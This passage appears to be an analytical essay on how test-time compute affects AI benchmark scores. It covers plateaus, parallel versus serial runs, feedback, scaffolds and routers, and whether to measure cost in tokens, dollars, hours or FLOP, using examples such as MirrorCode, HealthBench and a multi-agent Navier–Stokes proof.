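Both starting points are valid. Terminal-Bench allows 3.3 hours for its longest tasks, but half of its tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less. Applying those limits may stop many runs while performance is still rising quickly. A tester who allows the largest published budget for every task will miss very little further improvement.

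### Runs that last for days

Some projects go far beyond these budgets. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original program on any input and test its own version as it works. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tests stay hidden until the end so that a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs.

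Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. It also notes that many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. A $10 cap would have stopped the gotree run after 4% of its spending.

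The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation may still have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering of MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed* that the best models had not finished the benchmark's hardest programs, even with hundreds of millions of tokens or a billion. These programs have roughly 100,000 lines of code. His best guess was that more tokens would be enough, though he was very uncertain. He compared this with an experiment at Anthropic in which Nicholas Carlini had AI build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Carlini stopped when progress seemed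 to stagnate and attempts to speed up the output were introducing bugs. Adamczewski could not tell whether Carlini had reached the model's limit or only the limit of a budget of about $20,000.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave a coding agent the 630-line program that trains a small language model and had it look for ways to speed up the training. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. At a rate of one useful change per 35 experiments, a run of only a few experiments would probably find nothing. But Kahn doesn't report when the agent found each change, so we can't tell whether its progress was slowing. Much of the compute also went into training the small models rather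 than the agent's own reasoning.

OpenAI has measured how test-time compute affects its models' success on a single research problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture with arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute and plotted how often they succeeded.

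A benchmark average can rise because a larger budget solves a few more tasks, while results on most tasks stay the same. In a plot of a single problem like this one, a rise means that more compute has made that problem easier to solve. But OpenAI drew the curve only after a model had found the proof, so we can't use it to estimate how often more compute would help on open problems that no model has solved.

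### The cost of reaching the plateau

Brown's claim that testers can't reach the plateau is partly about money. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of $60 per attempt for AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and about $80 for the network attack. Five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost up to $21,300 per model. None of the ten models reached a plateau within that budget. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, ten times as many tokens would cost up to $213,000 per model on these tasks. Most academic groups could not afford that, though a large laboratory could.

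Time limits these tests more than money does. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A test of that length would take up more than a third of the seven weeks between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI now stops each attempt on its public leaderboard after seven days or 10 billion tokens.

Running every model to its plateau is therefore practical for HealthBench, where 16,000 tokens are enough, but impractical for AISI's cyber suite and the largest MirrorCode programs. Brown's objection holds for the benchmarks with the longest tasks.

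### Evidence that more compute stops helping or does harm

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that test-time compute has diminishing returns and that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. Diminishing returns are compatible with Brown's view, since the o1 plot already showed them. The disagreement is about the plateau, and AISI's results suggest that both sides can be right about different tasks and generations of models.

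Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy falls as models think for longer. They padded simple counting questions with irrelevant details, added misleading variables to prediction problems and set logic puzzles with many constraints. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as their reasoning grew. OpenAI's o-series models were better at ignoring the details but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed.

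The researchers designed these tasks to produce the effect, so their results show that curves can fall, but not how often. HealthBench, a benchmark not built for this purpose, provides some later evidence. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models abandoned good answers. On a curve that credits the best submission, the same behaviour appears as a plateau rather than a decline.

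### When curves keep rising

AISI's researchers think that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Most of the evidence fits this view. A model working on MirrorCode can run its program against the visible tests and see which ones still fail. Adamczewski similarly says that precise specifications let a model track its progress through a run many times longer than its context window. Karpathy's agent had a single number to improve, and he expects the method to work for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Models have no such check on HealthBench, and their scores there stay flat as compute grows.

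Humanity's Last Exam comes close to a direct test of how much a reliable check matters, because the same models attempted the same questions with and without one. Raising compute beyond the usual budget improved their scores by 15.5 points when the scaffold indicated whether each answer was correct, and by 8.3 points when it did not.

The method of using the compute has to include the check. Majority voting doesn't, because it counts answers without testing them. This may explain the early plateau that the Stanford slides report for Minerva.

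The task must also leave the model something useful to do. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that METR does not yet know the limits of extra tokens, but that some tasks clearly suit them better, such as large software projects that a model can split into parts and machine-learning experiments that reward many attempts. How far models can split a project is uncertain, as the Alignment Forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledges, but they are already good at picking up a project from written notes.

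SWE-Bench Pro is the main exception to the rule about checking. Models could run code on this benchmark, yet they gained almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens, probably because the benchmark's own tests decide the score, and a repair that runs successfully can still fail them. Almost all the unsolved runs ended with the model repeating an answer. When models received feedback from the scaffold that a repair had failed, they solved somewhat more tasks, which suggests that some runs had stopped because the model wrongly judged its repair correct.

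## One budget spent in different ways

A tester can use a budget of ten million tokens for one run of ten million tokens or ten separate runs of one million. The tester may allow one answer or hundreds, and may or may not tell the model when an answer is wrong. Each of these choices can change the score, so "performance at ten million tokens" has no definite meaning until the tester specifies them.

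### Picking the right answer out of several

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. With five independent attempts,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

But a user who picks one of the five answers at random is still right only 20% of the time, so the extra attempts help only if the user has a good way to choose among them.

One option is best-of-n, in which the model makes n attempts and a judge, often another language model, chooses among them. In an invented example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones, and the final answer is a random pick from those it accepts. With five attempts, the final answer is correct about 47% of the time. With 20 attempts, pass@20 is almost 99%, but the final answer is correct only 53% of the time. Further attempts won't help, because 47% of the answers this judge accepts are wrong however many attempts the model makes.

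Majority voting needs no judge, but it has a similar limit. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also requires answers that testers can count as identical. McFadyen and colleagues used pass@k partly because some of their benchmarks ask for programs or other structured output, for which no general voting rule exists.

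In July 2024, two months before o1, Bradley Brown (not Noam Brown), Jordan Juravsky and colleagues measured how far selection falls behind pass@k in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had a small Llama 3 model attempt each competition mathematics problem up to 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they chose the final answer by voting or with a trained scoring model, the share answered correctly rose by at most 0.9 percentage points over the same range, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

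Their results looked much better when tests could identify a correct answer. On a benchmark of bugs in real software, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. But the benchmark's own hidden tests identified the correct fixes, and a programmer fixing a new bug would not have those tests.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the trajectories from their main experiment to compare serial and parallel compute. For each total budget, they measured how often one trajectory solved a task within the whole budget, and how often at least one of ten solved it within a tenth of the budget. The table shows the results at each benchmark's full token limit, averaged over the six models.

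| Benchmark | One trajectory | Ten trajectories | Gain (points) | Total tokens at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

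Splitting the budget helps only when each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, that takes about 22,000 tokens per attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro it takes 2 to 3 million, probably because every new run has to read the code and find the fault again before it can try a repair. The gain on FrontierMath is very small, with two more solved out of 72 combinations of six models and 12 problems.

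The result for Humanity's Last Exam also shows why the pass@k formula can't be applied to a benchmark average. If every question had a 41.7% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would solve 99.5% of them. The actual figure was 60.6%, because models answer some questions correctly almost every time and others almost never.

The comparison matches the total token limits but not the number of tokens the models used. Most single runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended long before 5 million tokens, so ten runs of up to 500,000 tokens each probably used more in total, and part of the gain comes from tokens that the single run did not use. Many more runs reached the limit on Terminal-Bench, so it gives a better idea of the effect of splitting the same number of tokens across several runs.

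HealthBench's gain is the largest in the table but also the least reliable. The benchmark gives partial credit, so the researchers counted a task as solved if the score was above 0.38, the median over all trajectories. By that definition, a single trajectory passes about half the time.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made large errors. Among answers that two stronger models scored similarly, it scored 17% more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but pass@10 requires only one of ten attempts to score above the passing threshold. A score that is too high can therefore turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low often makes no difference. Some of the 28 points may come from these errors, but they can't explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge accepted only one of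 2,186 wrong answers in a similar check.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench. With only six models, the trend on any one benchmark could be due to chance.

A model that already solves most tasks also has less room to improve, which may account for part of the trend but can't explain why some scores fell. The falls fit McFadyen and colleagues' explanation that newer models gain more from a long run, though the falls on FrontierMath involve only 12 problems. If that explanation is right, a tester who splits the budget will see a smaller gap between old and new models than one who allows a single long run, even though both report the same total number of tokens.

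### When the model learns that it was wrong

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much the score rose from a trajectory's first submission to its best one, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
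| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time in both conditions. Further submissions raised accuracy to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models could not improve by working through a list of options. The models needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain.

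Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, its main effect was that models reached 90% of their gain by the fifth submission instead of the fourteenth.

McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where a check already exists outside the model, such as running code, verifying a formal proof or reading a tool's output. Hacking is such a case, since an intruder can usually see whether an attack worked. AISI told models when they had succeeded in its cyber tests, so they had feedback close to what a real attacker would have.

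Users are much less likely to have feedback on answers to open-ended expert questions. A patient who asks for medical advice has no physician's checklist to score the reply, and someone who could confirm an answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam would rarely need to ask it. Most users therefore can't get the 25.2-point gain.

On No Priors, Brown used sudoku to illustrate the most favourable case. A model could fill in numbers at random, check them against the rules and start again until they fit, so with enough compute it would solve any puzzle. Even with a reliable check, this could take a huge amount of compute, because a grid with 50 empty cells has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible fillings. At the other extreme, Brown said, a person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born and can't look it up will do no better after a week of thought than after five seconds.

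### Scaffolds and routers that look like better models

Brown told No Priors that he wrote the essay partly because a developer can easily beat an earlier model's score with a scaffold. Running the same model five times and taking the best response, or asking a judge to choose one, can produce a much higher score. The result looks like a better model in a benchmark grid, but the advantage may disappear when both systems have the same amount of compute.

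A scaffold that runs a model five times should be compared with the original model's performance curve at the same total compute. Five runs use five times the compute of one, which is about 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If the model gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a single run with five times the compute would score about 7 points higher, so the scaffold is an improvement only if it adds more than that.

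OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show that changing a setting can affect a score more than switching to a rival model. OpenAI's ultra setting coordinates several agents, which are copies of the model that work in parallel, each using tools on its own. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8% in its ordinary form and 91.9% in ultra mode, according to Tosea, whose guide copies OpenAI's chart. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, so the gain from ultra was almost four times Sol's ordinary lead over Mythos. OpenAI labelled the two Sol scores separately, so readers could see that they came from the same model.

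Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University had made a similar complaint in July 2024, in *AI Agents That Matter*. They compared several published coding agents with very simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of the simple methods ran the model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests in the problem. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that developers should report cost alongside accuracy and compare new agents with simple repetition.

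A single run is not always the best use of a given budget. In *Large Language Monkeys*, five attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model repaired more software faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less. That result again relied on using the benchmark's tests to identify a successful repair.

The same question arises for routing systems, which decide what model handles each part of a job and how much compute it uses. Some send a question to several models and combine their answers. Brown said on No Priors that he had seen evaluations in which this kind of consensus beat every individual model, and he believed the results. But he wanted to know whether the consensus would still win if one of those models could think for longer on the same total budget. A system that uses three models should therefore be compared with the strongest of them, given the combined budget of all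 three.

Brown was not sure that routing would win this comparison. He also warned that developers can tune a router to particular benchmarks, in which case the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. A router can still be worth having if it saves money. Kapoor and colleagues tested a simple one that began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only when the generated program failed the example tests.

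### The 10,000 agents that solved Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI used parallel compute on a far larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of whether their solutions can break down, one of its Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, because the flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof.

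According to OpenAI's figures, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in his post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after they started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

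Divided equally, 130 billion tokens come to 13 million per agent. That is slightly more than the limit of 10 million that McFadyen and colleagues set for a single run on FrontierMath, though their limit also counted the tokens a model read. Each agent used roughly as many tokens as one long benchmark run, and the total was large because there were so many agents.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's estimate is compatible with this. He calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, 130 billion would cost $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

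The 300 billion tokens in Willison's calculation are the total for all the problems OpenAI tried. OpenAI had started agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and 170 billion of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. An estimate of the compute needed to solve a problem of this kind, when no one knows in advance which one will be solved, should include those tokens too.

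In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown said that a team of agents finishes sooner than one agent but is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context. If the 10,000 agents all ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second. At that speed, one agent would need a century to write 130 billion tokens.

A single agent might need far fewer tokens, though. In a Chinese transcript of the interview, published by 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown says that on some benchmarks, four agents in GPT-5.6's ultra mode finish in half the time at twice the cost, and that 16 agents follow a similar pattern slightly less efficiently.

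If every fourfold increase in agents halved the time and doubled the tokens, 10,000 agents would work 100 times as fast as one and use 100 times as many tokens. One agent could then have found the proof with 1.3 billion tokens in about a year. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far, but it shows that 130 billion tokens spread over 10,000 agents may be equivalent to anything from about 1 billion to 130 billion tokens of uninterrupted work by one agent. Brown said that mathematics is easier to divide among agents than many tasks, while writing a novel can hardly be divided at all.

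OpenAI has not tried the problem with a single agent, according to the transcript, and a full set of comparisons at this scale would cost too much. Brown nevertheless said he would not give the multi-agent design even 10% of the credit. He attributed the proof mainly to a very capable general model that can work for a long time. Brown works on multi-agent systems himself, so he had no obvious reason to play down their contribution.

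His 10% is a judgement, and credit is hard to divide because the result may have depended on both the model and the number of agents. Ten thousand copies of a much weaker model might have found nothing, and one copy of the strong model might have needed months or years.

Brown's account of the Erdős unit distance problem suggests that a scaffold can make up for some of the difference between models. He told No Priors that after OpenAI announced its disproof of the conjecture, other people obtained one from GPT-5.5 by asking it to list possible approaches and then telling it to explore a promising one. He guessed that a scaffold that explored every approach without that help would cost between $1,000 and $100,000. The people who steered GPT-5.5 saved most of that money because they already knew the conjecture was false and could recognise which approach would work.

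## Tokens, dollars or hours

Brown would accept tokens, money or time on the horizontal axis of a performance curve. The choice can change which model ranks higher, as an example with two hypothetical models shows.

Model A scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 20 points from each tenfold increase. Model B scores 45% with 1 million tokens and gains 10. With t million tokens, their scores are

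A = 30 + 20 × log₁₀(t)

B = 45 + 10 × log₁₀(t)

A costs $2 per million tokens and B costs $10. Suppose also that A writes 50 tokens per second and B writes 100.

| Limit | Tokens A can use | Tokens B can use | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 10 million | 10 million | 50% | 55% |
| $50 | 25 million | 5 million | 58% | 52% |
| 24 hours | 4.3 million | 8.6 million | 43% | 54% |

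Neither model changes between the rows. On a logarithmic axis, changing the unit shifts each curve sideways without changing its slope. Because B's tokens cost five times as much as A's, switching from tokens to dollars shifts B's curve to the right relative to A's, by 0.7 of the distance between $1 and $10.

Token prices can differ fivefold, even between two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Willison, while *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10.

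### Tokens

Tokens are a good unit for a researcher who changes one thing about a single model, such as its prompt or scaffold, and wants to know whether the change helped. The researcher can set the token limit in advance, and anyone who repeats the test a year later can use the same limit even if prices have changed.

Comparing different models is harder because each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic changed its tokenizer between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and estimated that the same text would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. The developer Abhishek Ray measured an average of 1.325 times as many on real coding sessions and 1.47 times on technical documentation, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.35 is only 0.13 of a tenfold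 step, so a model that gains 10 points per step would lose about 1.3 points at the same token limit.

Differences in model size matter much more. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, so the same token budget can give the large model many times as much compute. The smallest model in *AgentDoG2*'s price list costs $0.10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs 500 times as much.

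Testers also disagree about which tokens to count. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. Providers store the part the model has already processed, known as cached input, and charge much less for it. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. These figures imply that an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one, and that the same runs would have cost about four times as much without caching.

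In Smékal's coding runs, the total number of tokens was 37 times the output, so in runs like these a limit of 10 million tokens that includes input leaves room for only about 270,000 tokens of output. A model that takes many short steps uses most of such a limit on rereading, while one that thinks longer between steps writes more for the same total. McFadyen and colleagues' limits also include input, but they exclude the tokens used by the model that judged the answers. Their paper gives the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. The difference hardly matters for short questions that a model answers without tools, but it would matter in coding runs like Smékal's.

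Hidden chains of thought add another uncertainty, since outsiders have to rely on the provider's token count. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) reports the length of the reasoning where the provider reveals it and the length of the whole output where it doesn't. Artificial Analysis used to count the tokens in its speed tests with one OpenAI tokenizer for all models. On 3 November 2026 it switched to the providers' counts, including reasoning tokens whose text they withhold, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The new counts are closer to what customers pay for, but a token is no longer the same amount of text for every model.

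### Dollars

Dollars suit a buyer choosing between models. They also let the buyer add cached input, output, tool fees and rented hardware into one total, which tokens can't do.

A buyer needs to know the cost of a finished task, because a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower token price cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons. The wording of a task also affects its cost. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short description of what the user wanted, spending rose by 29.7% with no clear change in the success rate.

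Dollars are a less reliable measure of compute because the same work can have several prices. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) puts the cost of a graphics processor at $0.90 per hour on the researchers' local cluster and about $3.48 at market rates. The market rate is almost four times the local one, which is 0.59 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. With the same number of dollars, model A would score almost 12 points higher at the local rate than at the market rate.

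Some models have a price of zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed K2 Horizon at $0.00, although its name indicates that it uses 23 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token.

Competition also affects prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price per token of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to about half within two quarters, and attributes the fall to the arrival of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The computation used per token can't have fallen that fast.

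A completed run's position on a dollar axis can still change. The cost of roughly $3,000 per puzzle for o3 on ARC-AGI was an estimate, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. ARC Prize later decided that o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, was a better guide and raised the figure to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The estimate rose tenfold, although the number of tokens o3 had produced was unchanged. By September 2026 OpenAI was charging $8 per million output tokens for o3 and $60 for the older o1, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

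Dollar charts go out of date quickly. The cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months, according to a speaker from Artificial Analysis whose talk is summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Reaching the best available performance, however, continues to require higher spending, according to research by Gundlach and colleagues that METR quotes in a review of ways to measure agents.

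If B's developer cuts its price from $10 to $2 per million tokens, $50 will buy 25 million tokens. With those, B scores 59% and overtakes A's 58%, but a chart made the week before would still show A ahead at $50. Readers can recalculate the costs if testers publish the date of their prices and separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens.

### Hours

Hours measure how long someone has to wait, which matters to a person at a computer and to a laboratory with a release date. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. For someone waiting for the result, this comparison is more useful than token counts.

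Time is a poor measure of compute when a system runs many copies of a model at once, because extra copies add compute without adding hours. OpenAI, for example, ran 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes.

The speed of a model also depends on who runs it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models (those anyone can download), found that they often charge similar prices for the same model but differ widely in waiting time and speed. Artificial Analysis tests each service every six hours and averages five days of results, but it tests from one region of the United States, which may favour providers with servers nearby. Some providers also store a model's parameters less precisely to make it faster, which can lower the quality of its answers.

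A time limit therefore gives more tokens to whichever model has the faster servers. If B's provider doubled its speed, B would score about 57% in 24 hours instead of 54%, though the model itself would be no better.

### When experiments cost more than thinking

In research tasks, much of the time and money may go to experiments that an agent launches. Token counts don't include these experiments, such as the training runs that Karpathy's coding agent used to test its changes.

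METR (2026) measured this kind of spending in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. It gave agents continuous access to four servers with Nvidia H100 processors to look for improvements to a record from March 2026. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If the share is 80%, a $10,000 run includes $2,000 of model use, and a model that needs half as many tokens for the same experiments saves 10% of the total.

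METR thinks its setup was wasteful because agents always had servers available and ran many experiments they may not have needed. A better design would probably lower the share. But agents that choose their experiments well would then have an advantage, and a chart of scores against tokens would not include the money they saved.

METR recommends measuring spending in dollars, including the cost of experiments, partly because human work can be plotted on the same axis. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, on each 1% improvement in training time. It then estimated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent for the same money. For the models it tested, this was between $0 and $3,000. METR acknowledges that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, but it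 could not have made the comparison in tokens or computing time.

Hours can also include the time experiments take, if the tester times the whole run. Artificial Analysis leaves out the time tools take to run between a model's responses. Its figures are good for comparing models' speed, but they understate how long a user waits for an agent that has to compile a program or train a model.

### Counting operations or energy

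Test-time compute literally means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count. A model with 23 billion active parameters needs roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process 10 million tokens.

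Measuring compute in FLOP would account for model size, which token counts don't, and exclude the margins and discounts that distort prices. But outsiders can seldom calculate FLOP for closed models, because developers rarely publish their parameter counts. Artificial Analysis charts model size only for open-weight models. Willison (2026) compared one of these, Qwen 3.8 27B, with OpenAI's Luna and could say only that Luna was presumably a lot bigger.

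Counting FLOP also misses some savings. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which is about training, points out that developers can reduce training time without reducing FLOP by keeping processors busier or using less precise arithmetic. The same techniques make trained models cheaper to run.

Energy would capture those savings, but it is just as hard for outsiders to measure, since a provider's processors usually serve many customers at once. It also gives strange results when models are compared with people. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It calculated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, about 19,000 times less.

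### How ARC-AGI and Artificial Analysis measure cost

ARC-AGI's main chart plots score against cost per task. ARC Prize calculates the cost from public retail prices, not from what providers spend. Lines connect each model's results at different reasoning levels, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. When a model has no price yet, ARC Prize uses the price of a similar model and marks the cost as provisional.

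Such a line can have an odd shape, as GPT-6 Astra's results show on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

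| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

From medium effort upwards, the standard scaffold's scores rise as its costs fall, so the line moves left as it climbs. A model that thinks harder before each move probably works out the rules sooner and needs fewer moves. This doesn't mean that spending less improves performance. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

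Artificial Analysis plots its Intelligence Index against cost per task as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, it multiplies the tokens a model used by the prices for input, cached input and output, and then weights each benchmark by its share of the index:

cost per task = Σ wᵢ × (cost of benchmark i ÷ number of tasks in benchmark i)

where wᵢ is the weight of benchmark i. The weights make a large difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index has nine benchmarks with 5,156 tasks between them, and 3,000 of those are questions from a single test of factual knowledge. They would make up 58% of a simple average, but they have a weight of 15%. A set of 91 long office tasks has the same weight. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it described a simple average, so the earlier costs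 may not be comparable with the current ones.

The cost uses each model's typical rate of cached input, measured continuously, instead of the rate during the test. It therefore doesn't exactly match what Artificial Analysis paid, but it is more useful to an ordinary customer.

The company also charts time and output tokens per task. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 and 6.4 minutes per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99 and 3.7 minutes. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. The cost chart has a Pareto line through the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models made up most of that line in November, although Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score.

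Both organisations' charts show the cost the testers measured after a run, not a limit they set beforehand. A model that averages $1 per task may have cost ten cents on most tasks and $20 on a few, and the chart can't show how it would have scored if the testers had stopped every attempt at $1.

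## Ranking models when their curves cross

A buyer choosing a model, a journalist covering a launch and a regulator deciding which systems to examine would all like a single number. To be useful, it would have to be as short as a benchmark score and also show how much compute the model could use.

If one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, most summaries rank the two correctly. Crossing curves are harder. Models A and B, the invented pair from the comparison of tokens, dollars and hours, have curves that cross where

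30 + 20 × log₁₀(t) = 45 + 10 × log₁₀(t)

which gives log₁₀(t) = 1.5, or about 32 million tokens. Both models score 60% there. B is better below that budget and A is better above it. In dollars they cross much earlier, at about $13 per task, because B's tokens cost five times as much.

### Five summaries of one curve

METR's review of methods for measuring agents lists the ways a tester could summarize a curve. The table applies five of them to A and B, and shows two versions of each one whose result depends on a further choice.

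| Summary | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 10 million tokens | 50% | 55% | B |
| Score at 100 million tokens | 70% | 65% | A |
| Score where another million tokens adds under 1 point | 49% | 51% | B |
| Score where another million tokens adds under 0.1 points | 69% | 61% | A |
| Cost of reaching 40% | $6.32 | $3.16 | B |
| Cost of reaching 50% | $20.00 | $31.62 | A |
| Gain per tenfold increase | 20 points | 10 points | A |
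| Score net of cost, if a solved task is worth $100 | 34 | 37 | B |
| Score net of cost, if a solved task is worth $1,000 | 54 | 47 | A |

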